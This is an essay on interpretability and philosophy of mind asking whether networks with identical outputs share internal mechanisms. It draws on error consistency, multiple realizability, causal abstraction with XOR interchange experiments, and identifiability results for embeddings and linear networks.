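Two networks can run the same procedure and make different errors because their learned settings differ. Suppose the task is to say whether a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 exceeds 0.5. Each network compares the input with a stored threshold, but one learned a threshold of 0.45 and the other 0.55. The first network is wrong between 0.45 and 0.5, and the second between 0.5 and 0.55. Each is right on 95% of inputs, and their errors never overlap, so they match in correctness on 90% of inputs. Independent errors would give 90.5%, so their error consistency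 κ is about −0.05. Judged by κ alone, the two networks look unrelated. Random noise in the activations would have a similar effect, since independent errors give a κ of 0 on average.

The score can also be too high. Suppose two networks solve a task perfectly by different procedures, but 10% of the test items are mislabelled. Both networks will be marked wrong on exactly those items, so κ will be 1.

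Geirhos and colleagues treated similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy, but the threshold networks show that this holds only if a strategy includes its numerical settings. In Pylyshyn's calculator example, the last digit of an answer may be off by one because of the size of the calculator's registers, the slots that hold numbers, rather than its program. Two calculators that run the same program with different register sizes can therefore disagree. They fail the full test for strong equivalence, since register size belongs to the architecture, but a person who understood the program in one would understand it in the other. If the purpose of universality is to carry understanding from one network to the next, full strong equivalence is a stricter test than necessary.

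An intervention can show whether two networks use different procedures or the same procedure with different settings. If a researcher moves the first network's threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 and it then makes exactly the second network's errors, the two differ only in that threshold. The researcher still confirms this by comparing outputs, but needs a hypothesis about the mechanism to know what to change.

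Detailed errors can even reveal a procedure without access to a system's internals. Pylyshyn cites work by Brown, Burton and others, who reconstructed the rules children follow in subtraction from their mistakes alone. Mistakes that had looked random fit a large set of specific faulty steps, a pattern that an agreement score does not capture.

### Can a trained network be a look-up table?

Defenders of the functional yardstick can make the strong reply that Block's machine could not exist for any rich domain. Block himself considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour of conversation, which rests on admittedly arbitrary assumptions but far exceeds the number of particles in the universe. No network could store a table of that size, and no training set could supply it. A network that answers well on inputs absent from its training data must be doing something other than looking up that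 data.

Block responds that the machine only has to be logically possible. A logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but the functional yardstick, as a claim about trained networks, depends on which mechanisms training actually produces. The functionalist reply therefore stands on this point, and Block's machine alone is no reason to doubt that two language models with matching outputs work alike.

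The reply is weaker for the small tasks on which researchers can identify mechanisms most reliably. A network could store a lookup table for Sun and Toneva's task, because the table needs to list only the 3,628,800 rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 10 and can return "no" for any other input.

Ruling out lookup tables also involves a claim about internals. Block considers amending the definition of intelligence to giving sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. He answers that this already sets a condition on the inner process, so its proponents have accepted psychologism. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) builds such a condition into functionalism by counting a table as equivalent to another system only if the table supports the same interventions and internal readouts. A table that met this condition would no longer be a mere table,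 because its physical organisation would realise the same structure as the other system.

Systems that don't use tables can also produce the same behaviour by different procedures. Block's Martians are one example, and a computer that worked out a person's replies by simulating each of their neurons would be another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example with two tiny networks. One has four noisy units that feed back into one another, and the other passes signals forward along a chain. At the delay at which they respond, both give every output with the same probability for every input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. But they differ in φ, a measure from consciousness science of how far a system works as an integrated whole, which is 0.28 bits for the first and 0 for the second. The paper proves that,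 for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with the same input-output behaviour at that delay and a φ of 0. It doesn't show that training tends to produce such twins.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue against those who ignore the details of any one mechanism because many are possible. Their example is someone learning chess by watching. Chess doesn't depend on the shape of the pieces, but seeing that the pieces in the front row all have the same shape is a good clue that they move alike.

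### The cost of finding mechanisms

The most practical objection is that researchers can compare outputs in minutes but must work out mechanisms before they can compare them. Adolfi and van Rooij, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, call this task "circuit cracking", which means finding the circuit that suffices to produce a given behaviour in a given network for a given stimulus. Researchers can't try every possibility, because a network with just 100 components has about 10^30 subsets of components. They use shortcuts, but a benchmark like ReSi would still need a reliable explanation of all ten networks in a test before it could score any measure.

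The difficulty of comparing mechanisms doesn't change what universality means. Pylyshyn argues that a claim with definite truth conditions is scientifically sound even if nobody yet knows how to test it. If it is too hard to check whether two networks share a circuit, researchers don't know whether the circuit is universal, and an easier test of something else doesn't change that.

Comparing mechanisms can also be much easier than discovering them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, an experimenter choosing between two known networks reaches odds of 20 to 1 on the right one in about 17 trials by recording a single interior unit, and in about four by recording all four units. But in related networks with several unrecorded units, recordings of any length leave a third of φ undetermined.

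Sun and Toneva try to avoid the need for candidates with a method that estimates whether two models share a mechanistic explanation without first finding either model's explanation. They applied it to toy models and to pretrained language models. This would remove much of the work, but someone still has to check the method on models whose procedures are known, as Sun and Toneva did with hand-written ones. The objection still largely holds for large trained networks, where nobody knows the procedures in advance. Any mechanistic ground truth there also depends on each network having one mechanism to find, which is disputed.

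## Sameness at a chosen level: Marr and multiple realizability

The two calculators with different register sizes count as alike for someone who wants to understand their program, but not for someone who wants to predict the last digit of an answer. A third view of universality extends this point to neural networks, holding that whether two networks are the same inside has no answer until the person asking chooses a level of description. On this view, people who favor matching outputs and people who favor matching mechanisms are comparing networks at different levels, and either side goes wrong only when it treats a result at one level as a result at another.

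### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. In urging researchers who study network internals to adopt this scheme, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the system does, in this case addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as writing them in decimal, adding the least significant digits first and carrying. The implementational level describes the parts that carry out the steps, which may be gears or silicon. In a neural network, these parts are the particular weights and activations.

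Suppose four machines sort lists of numbers. Two use selection sort, which finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it into the next position. The other two use insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. All four store numbers in binary, but in each pair one machine uses a high voltage for 1 and the other a low voltage. Given the list 2, 3, 1, all four finish with 1, 2, 3, but after one step the selection machines hold 1, 3, 2 while the insertion machines still hold 2, 3, 1.

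The four machines are all the same at the computational level, fall into two kinds at the algorithmic level, and all differ at the implementational level. We can count Sun and Toneva's hand-written transformers in the same way. They address one problem with six procedures in 600 implementations, or with two procedures if we only distinguish models that sort from models that count.

Naming one of Marr's levels may not be enough to settle the count. Marr put the choice of representation at the algorithmic level, so if one machine in each pair used decimal instead of running at a different voltage, there would be four kinds at that level rather than two. Someone who thinks the choice of numerals is a detail would still count two.

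Systems that match at a fine level can still differ at a coarser one. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for 1, and OR if low stands for 1. Two physically identical circuits can therefore compute different functions, depending on how the devices around them use the voltages.

He and colleagues ask researchers to state the level of each claim. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb form is algorithmic. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number is implementational. Saying that two models "handle agreement in the same way" could mean any of these. Claims of universality are also ambiguous. Olah and colleagues hoped to find the same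 weight structure in many models, which is an implementational standard, while the weak universality of Chughtai and colleagues requires only common principles. Models could fail the first standard and still meet the second.

Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, propose using findings at each of Marr's levels to constrain the others, with factual recall in language models as their running example. Outputs can provide such a constraint when we compare networks, because two networks that give different outputs for the same input can't be running the same procedure with the same settings.

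### Multiple realizability

Philosophers of mind have argued about a closely related question since 1967, when Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that every type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem capable of pain, so the theory requires a physical-chemical state that all of them have when, and only when, they are in pain. Putnam thought it almost certain that no such state exists. The theory covered every mental state, so a single mental state with different physical bases in different creatures would refute it. Multiple realizability is the thesis that one mental kind can have many such bases, or realizers.

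Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in 1974. Reducing psychology to physics would require laws that link each psychological kind to a physical kind. If pain has many realizers, the physical side of the link is a long list joined by "or", which is unlikely to be a kind in physics or to appear in any physical law. Fodor's best-known example is money, which may consist of coins, banknotes or sea shells. Economists can state laws about money, although its realizers have no interesting physical property in common.

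If neural networks are like money, there could be good general laws about what networks do even if their circuits have little in common.

David Lewis replied to Putnam that identities can hold within a domain. "There is only one winning lottery number" can be true even if the number is 03 this week and was 61 last week, as long as we mean one per week. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Universality claims are often restricted in this way. For example, Chughtai and colleagues' strong version covers only models with similar training. Each restriction makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, and in the extreme case each claim covers only one network.

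### Which differences count

Other critics doubt that one kind has many realizers. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour makes no difference to pulling corks. The same goes for a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, since both metals are stiff enough. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew are better candidates for different realizations, because they pull the cork by different means.

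Shapiro turns this into a dilemma. If two realizers share the properties that matter for the job, they are the same realization. If they don't, they are different kinds of thing, and the only generalizations that cover both are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps catch mice. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale add that cases of multiple realization often arise because philosophers describe psychological states such as pain coarsely and brains finely. When both are described at the same grain, they argue, psychological differences line up with differences in the brain.

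Systems that look different at a coarse grain can match at a finer one. John Bickle points out that the nervous systems of flies, sea slugs and mice look very different as wholes but use the same molecular signalling pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins in this pathway vary across species.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro later proposed a stricter test for multiple realization. Two systems must do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to their doing the same thing. When experimenters rerouted input from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, the ferrets could see, but worse than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro don't count this as multiple realization because the change in the brain came with a change in function. They also deny that identical behaviour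 in identical circumstances establishes that two systems perform the same psychological function. Matching outputs therefore can't establish even the sameness of function that their test requires, before anyone compares mechanisms.

The test leaves room for judgement. In 2012 Shapiro and Polger used it to argue that the camera eyes of vertebrates and the compound eyes of insects are not a case of multiple realization, because eyes with different light-sensitive chemicals also respond to different light. In their 2016 book, the same pair of eyes passes a revised version of the test.

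Miłkowski, in *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, draws a more general lesson from two compatible IBM computers. The 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors, but they shared a logical diagram and ran the same programs. Miłkowski denies that they are multiple realizations of one computation. If "the same computation" ignores speed, the difference between tubes and transistors is irrelevant and doesn't make them different realizations. If it includes speed, the two machines don't perform the same computation, because the 709 is six times slower. Miłkowski lists five ways to define what a computer computes, from its input-output function to its connections with other devices, and concludes that the choice depends on the investigator's interests. Once a definition is chosen, whether two machines perform the same computation is still a matter of fact.

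### Retinas, lobsters and neural networks

Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* defends multiple realizability with the example of lateral inhibition in vision. In the eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals, strongly stimulated cells dampen the signals of their neighbours, which sharpens edges. The crab does this with a near-random tangle of fibres and the transmitter histamine, while mammals use orderly layers of specialized cells, a different transmitter and electrical connections between cells. Engineers have also built lateral inhibition into silicon chips.

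According to the standard account, lateral inhibition explains why crabs and mammals both see Mach bands, illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient. This generalization covers very different mechanisms and isn't dull, so Shapiro's dilemma fails if the account is right. Weiskopf acknowledges that the account may be wrong, but replies that lateral inhibition would still have several realizers.

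Weiskopf also answers the complaint about grain. A scientist who knows what a brain region does and is trying to find out how has to consider several detailed mechanisms for one loosely described function, so it makes sense to describe the function coarsely and the mechanisms finely during the search. Researchers who ask whether two networks with matching outputs share a circuit are in the same position.

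The closest biological parallel to networks with different random starts is a three-neuron circuit that drives digestion in lobsters. Researchers simulated millions of versions with different connections, and 452,516 of them produced the right rhythm even by narrow criteria. Weiskopf counts each of these as a different way of building the circuit. Shapiro might disagree. He argues that a slow and a fast spring-driven watch that differ only in the length of the spring are the same realization, while a digital watch is a different one. The lobster simulations differ in more than one setting, but some may only offset a weaker connection in one place with a stronger one elsewhere. Aizawa accepts such compensating differences as multiple realization.

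Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that minds can be realized in many ways, because what a system must do limits what it can be made of. Corkscrews and mousetraps have a single purpose, whereas the brain's processing is closely tied to its metabolism, so few other materials could do everything it does. Cao takes the success of neural network models as support for this view, since demanding tasks seem to favour particular architectures, but also regards these models as fairly successful alternative realizations of narrow abilities. By this reasoning, networks that must meet a broad set of demands have less room to differ internally than networks trained on a narrow task.

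McGrath and Russin, by contrast, see networks as the most plausible man-made realizations of human abilities so far, and use them to argue against Bechtel and Mundale. To say that a language model and a person share a "brain state", one would have to define brain areas purely by function. But a brain area defined that way could itself be realized in many ways, in silicon or in tissue, so the same problem recurs one level down. McGrath and Russin therefore accept that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but hold that physical details can still be good evidence about psychological kinds, as in their chess example. Likewise, two networks may share an algorithm at a high level while each network's circuits remain the best evidence of what that algorithm is.

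### The relevance test applied to networks

Reordering a layer's neurons, and their outgoing weights to match, changes the neurons' numbering but not how the network reaches its answer, just as repainting a corkscrew doesn't change how it pulls a cork.

Rotating a layer's activations is harder to classify. Suppose a layer produces activations h and the next layer receives W·h, where W is a matrix of weights. If we rotate the activations by R and replace W with W·R⁻¹, the next layer still receives W·R⁻¹·R·h = W·h, so for that layer the rotation changes only the implementation. But the rotation does matter to how the first layer produces its activations. The rule that replaces negative values with zero applies to each neuron separately, so it could never produce the negative values that a rotated layer may contain. Rotation therefore matters to claims about what single neurons detect, but not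 to claims about what information the next layer receives. This is one reason researchers who match neurons one by one find less universality than those who compare networks up to a rotation.

The XOR networks A and B are more like a winged and a waiter's corkscrew. They compute exactly the same function, so Polger and Shapiro's reason for dismissing the ferrets does not apply to them. Their differences also contribute to the shared result, because A needs its AND neuron only to cancel its OR neuron on (1,1), while B has nothing to cancel. But the two threshold networks that give different outputs only for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 are like Shapiro's slow and fast watches.

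### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns "the same at this level" into a condition that experiments can check. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the general theory. It treats both the network L and a simple algorithm H as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that fixes each variable's value from the values of others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for example by holding a neuron at zero. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is that, for every allowed intervention i,

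τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to H and running that. In the simplest version, each variable of H corresponds to its own group of neurons, and some neurons may correspond to no variable. Two networks are the same at the level of H if H is a causal abstraction of both.

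The usual experiment is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher copies part of a network's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes the sum of the first two at some location. The researcher runs it on 4, 5, 6, copies the activations at that location, and inserts them into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

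Algorithm H computes the XOR of a and b by first computing O = a OR b and N = a AND b, then outputting 1 if O is 1 and N is 0. Testing whether H describes network A starts by matching O with A's first hidden neuron and N with its second.

1. Choose a base input, say (1,1), and a source input, say (1,0).
2. Run H on the source, which gives N = 0. Run H on the base with N held at that value. O is still 1, so H outputs 1 instead of its usual 0.
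3. Run network A on the source and record its second hidden neuron, which is 0. Run A on the base with that neuron held at 0. The output neuron computes 1 − 0 = 1.
4. Compare the two outputs, which agree here, and repeat for all 16 pairs of base and source and for both variables.

Network A agrees with H on all 32 swaps. We can test H on network B by matching O with the neuron for "only a" and N with the neuron for "only b". Both neurons are 0 on the base (1,1), and the neuron for "only b" is also 0 on the source (1,0), so swapping in its source value leaves B's output at 0, while H outputs 1. If any positive output counts as 1, B agrees with H on 20 of the 32 swaps, and also on 20 when the neurons are matched the other way round. H is therefore a causal abstraction of A but not of B, even though the two networks always give the same outputs when no values are swapped.

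The share of swaps that agree is called interchange intervention accuracy, and trained networks seldom reach 100%. Network B gets 62.5% on an algorithm that it doesn't implement, so a partial score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared two networks on a hard set of logical inferences between sentences. A version of BERT that got 88% of items right partly realized the structure of a logical algorithm for the task, while a simpler network that got 46% right showed no such structure. Because the two networks differed greatly in accuracy, the study doesn't show how often trained networks with matching outputs fail to share an algorithm.

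Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on which translations between the two researchers allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where two matching pairs count as alike and so do two mismatched pairs. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Researchers could not find this algorithm in the network when they treated sets of neurons as its variables, but they could after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. Someone who regards rotation as a real difference would have to say that the network does not implement the algorithm in the required sense.

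### Levels that are too coarse

A critic can object that this view makes universality too easy to establish, since any two networks with matching outputs are the same at a coarse enough level. Causal abstraction makes the objection precise, because an algorithm with only two variables, input and output, is an abstraction of every network that computes the same function. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues classify behavioural tests as abstraction by such a two-variable chain.

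Adding an intermediate variable doesn't necessarily help. Suppose H has only one, the XOR of the inputs, which it then outputs, and that variable is matched to the whole hidden layer. Swapping the whole layer carries over everything the output depends on, so the output always becomes the source's output. Networks A and B both pass perfectly, as would any other one-hidden-layer network that computes XOR. The test can separate networks only if the algorithm divides the work among parts that the researcher can swap independently.

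The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. Having the same input-output function is a legitimate level of sameness, and it is what the functional yardstick measures, but it doesn't imply a shared circuit. Shapiro's complaint about dull generalizations also applies. If we know only that A and B both compute XOR, we know their outputs on four inputs but not how either network will respond to an intervention.

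A level is worth using if sameness at that level supports the predictions we want to make. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend this standard for single systems. If a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces follows the general algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows, which the original test did not include. If the child fails, the algorithm was a poor explanation, however well it fitted the original answers. For two networks, the corresponding test is whether a finding about one, such as the effect of an intervention or an error on unfamiliar inputs, also holds for the other.

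This standard still doesn't pick out one level, because people want to predict different things. It also needs a limit on the translations, because sufficiently complicated ones can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Some disputes, perhaps including the one over whether networks trained on clock-style addition use one algorithm or several, may continue because the two sides have chosen different levels. A researcher who picks the level after seeing the results can nearly always get the preferred answer, either finding sameness by describing networks with the same function only by their inputs and outputs, or finding difference by comparing separately trained networks weight by weight. A universality claim is testable only if researchers state the level and the permitted translations before they make the comparison.

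## Whether identical outputs fix the internal representation

The strongest evidence outputs can provide is that two networks assign the same probability to every answer on every possible input. XOR networks A and B agree on every input and still have different hidden layers, but they are tiny and hand-written. Identifiability theory studies more generally which changes to a network's internals preserve its function, since two networks with the same function can differ internally only by those changes. In the last hidden layer of a language model, only a narrow set of changes preserves the function. In earlier layers, there can be so many that a similarity score for two networks with the same function could take almost any value.

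### Equal probabilities and the last hidden layer

Language models and most classifiers compute their output probabilities in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), the activations of its last hidden layer, which researchers call the embedding. Each possible answer y, such as a class or a next word, has its own vector g(y), called the unembedding. The probability of an answer is

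p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give equal probabilities for every input and answer, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. In other words, f(x) = A·f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input. The result applies to GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, among others. The two models may have different architectures and depths, but their embeddings must have the same number of dimensions, M.

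The proof takes three steps.

1. Pick two answers, y₀ and y₁, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel. Since both models give the same ratio, taking logarithms gives f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₀)).
2. Do the same for M different answers, always comparing with y₀. Put the M difference vectors of each model into the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
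3. If L is invertible, then f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on x, so it is the A of the theorem.

The last step needs M independent difference vectors, which takes at least M + 1 possible answers. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of at most a few thousand dimensions. The image classifier ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer, so it can meet the condition on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but not on a data set with 100. XOR networks A and B each have two hidden neurons and only two possible answers, so the theorem does not apply to them. When the condition fails, equal outputs still fix the part of the embedding that the output layer uses, but not the rest.

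*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) extends the result to output layers that also add a constant to each answer's score. The embeddings can then also differ by a shift, because the constants can cancel its effect on the scores.

If outputs are the yardstick, the theorem also implies that a similarity measure for this one layer should ignore any invertible linear map, as CCA does and CKA does not. Suppose an embedding has 100 uncorrelated directions with equal variance, and we stretch one of them tenfold and shrink the unembeddings along it to compensate. No output changes and CCA stays at 1, but linear CKA between the old and new embeddings is only about 0.2. Yet CCA tracked behaviour poorly in the comparison by Bo and colleagues, where the models' outputs were far from equal. The measure that suits exactly equal outputs may therefore be a bad choice when outputs are only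 similar.

### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly equal probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linearly related embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this implication fails when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common measure. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for each answer to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero only if the models give equal probabilities.

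Their counterexample is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, each class has an unembedding of length ρ that points in its own direction, and the embeddings of the class's inputs cluster around that direction. The second model is the same, except that some classes have swapped places, along with their clusters and unembeddings. Every input is still at the same angle to its own class's unembedding, but some clusters have new neighbours, and for suitable swaps no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the same class for every input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero while the embeddings do not change.

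Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs of models for increasing values of ρ.

| Length of unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs become almost indistinguishable, but the embeddings have essentially no linear relation in any row. It also follows that if each training input has a single correct label, two models with unrelated embeddings can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss.

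The KL divergence is barely affected by the difference because it gives improbable answers almost no weight, whereas the proof of the theorem uses the probability ratios of all answers equally. Suppose one model looks at a picture of a truck and gives "automobile" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "ship" 10⁻⁸, while another model swaps these two probabilities. Both give "truck" nearly all the remaining probability. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0009, but their log ratios of "automobile" to "truck" differ by 9.2. That ratio carries information about where the truck lies in the embedding space relative to automobiles.

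Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance that compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. Roughly, it measures how much the gap between the two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. In the simulated pairs, the distance stayed near 1.32 for every ρ. The guarantee is weak, since even with two dimensions it rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.25.

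They also trained networks on a toy task, sorting points in a plane into classes by angle. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to one another by the new distance and had more similar embeddings. This agrees with Roeder and colleagues, who found that embeddings approached a linear relation as the networks, the data and the amount of training grew.

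Nielsen and colleagues present two image classifiers as evidence that the problem arises in practice. Both were ResNet18 models with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one, the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table above. The pair shows that equally good models can have different embeddings, but the models' output distributions were not nearly equal.

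A follow-up gives better evidence about training. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the distance is the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. A small logit distance d guarantees similar embeddings:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

Here μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small logit distance unless every probability is at least some τ. In that case, the squared logit distance d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is 0.0001, that factor is about 3.4 million, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that d² is below about 340.

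The follow-up tested distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". On a synthetic task with seven classes, teachers and students all reached 99.9% accuracy, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the students. However, students trained to minimise the KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with their teacher, while students trained to match its logits had 0.999. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations were 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.76 for the logit students, with accuracies of 48% and 49%. On pictures of birds, linear classifiers could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's embeddings, but did little better than guessing from the KL students' embeddings. Part of the gap reflects how well each kind of training worked, because on the synthetic and bird data the logit students ended up closer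 to the teacher even in KL divergence.

These results matter for benchmarks that use model outputs to grade similarity measures. ReSi compares class probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, and the follow-up proves that this divergence has essentially the same weakness when some probabilities are tiny. Comparing logits would constrain the last hidden layer much more tightly and would take no extra computation for anyone who has the models.

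### One function, many hidden layers

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to them as an open problem. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much a hidden layer can vary, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights and no non-linear activation function, so its hidden activations are h = W₁x and its output is W₂h = W₂W₁x.

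The second layer can undo any invertible linear map Q of these activations, just as a later layer can undo a rotation. If QW₁ replaces W₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ replaces W₂, the output for every input stays the same, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The hidden activations change from h to Qh. To see what this does to similarity scores, put the inputs into the columns of a matrix X. The similarity matrix, which holds the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, changes as follows:

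XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X → XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

The two matrices are equal for every X if QᵀQ is the identity, that is, if Q is a rotation or a reflection. Other choices of Q generally change which inputs have similar representations.

Suppose a linear network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so the network copies its input. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ doesn't change the output. For example, if Q stretches the first hidden direction by 3, the hidden activations for the input x₃ = (1,1) become (3,1), and W₂Q⁻¹ divides the first number by 3, so the output is still (1,1). Stretching the second direction instead also preserves the output. But the two stretches change the inner products of the hidden activations differently. In the original network, the hidden activations for x₃ have an inner product of 1 with those for x₁ = (1,0) and also with those for x₂ = (0,1). These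 inner products become 9 and 1 when Q stretches the first direction, and 1 and 9 when it stretches the second. The inner product between the activations for x₁ and x₂ is 0 in all three cases.

| Pair of inputs | Original network | First direction stretched | Second direction stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 | 9 |

In the original network, x₃ is as close to x₁ as to x₂. One stretched network places x₃ closer to x₁ and the other places it closer to x₂, although all three networks copy every input perfectly. Correlating the two stretched columns gives an RSA score of −0.32. CCA would still be 1, because Q is an invertible linear map.

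CCA no longer solves this problem when the hidden layer can hold more information than the task requires. Such a layer can carry information about its inputs that doesn't affect the answer, as long as the second layer ignores or cancels it. A linear map can't then recover the fuller representation from one that keeps only what the task requires.

### Which solutions have a fixed geometry

Braun and colleagues work out every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of this two-layer network, and they distinguish four types of solution by what else each one minimises. General linear solutions have no further requirement. Least-squares solutions also minimise the size of the combined map W₂W₁, so they don't respond to input directions absent from the training data. Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest total of squared hidden activations and squared second-layer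 weights. Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest total of squared weights in both layers.

| Solution type | What it minimises besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of W₂W₁ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and W₂ | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm | W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the data |

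Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fix its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which weights the network has. They illustrate the difference with a task that links items to their positions in a tree. A general linear solution can arrange the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant and still make no errors. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items closer together in the tree have more similar activations.

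Comparisons between networks therefore depend heavily on the type of solution. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among the solutions of one type and compared them as they drifted. Linear predictivity depended more on the types of the two networks than on whether they computed the same function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably if either network was task-agnostic and stayed constant if both were task-specific. However, a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network were not perfectly similar even when they computed the same function, so a fixed geometry for each type does not make networks of different types alike.

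Braun and colleagues then considered three things that could push a network towards a task-specific solution. Low error on new data doesn't favour task-specific solutions. Neither does robustness to input noise, because least-squares solutions are the most robust and many of them are task-agnostic. Robustness to weight noise does favour them, and under the noise Braun and colleagues assume, only minimum representation-norm solutions are the most robust.

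Test error and sensitivity to input noise depend only on a network's function, so two networks with the same function must match on both. Weight noise acts inside the network, where an error in a second-layer weight is multiplied by the hidden activation that feeds it, and an error in a first-layer weight is multiplied by the second-layer weights that follow. In the copying example, the expected extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations for the inputs and the squared second-layer weights. That sum is 4 + 2 = 6 for the original network and 20 + 1.1 = 21.1 for either stretched one. Weight noise can therefore separate networks that no test of their outputs could, but only because it changes their internals.

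### Networks with non-linear neurons

In networks with non-linear neurons, an arbitrary Q would usually change the function, but some other changes would not. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

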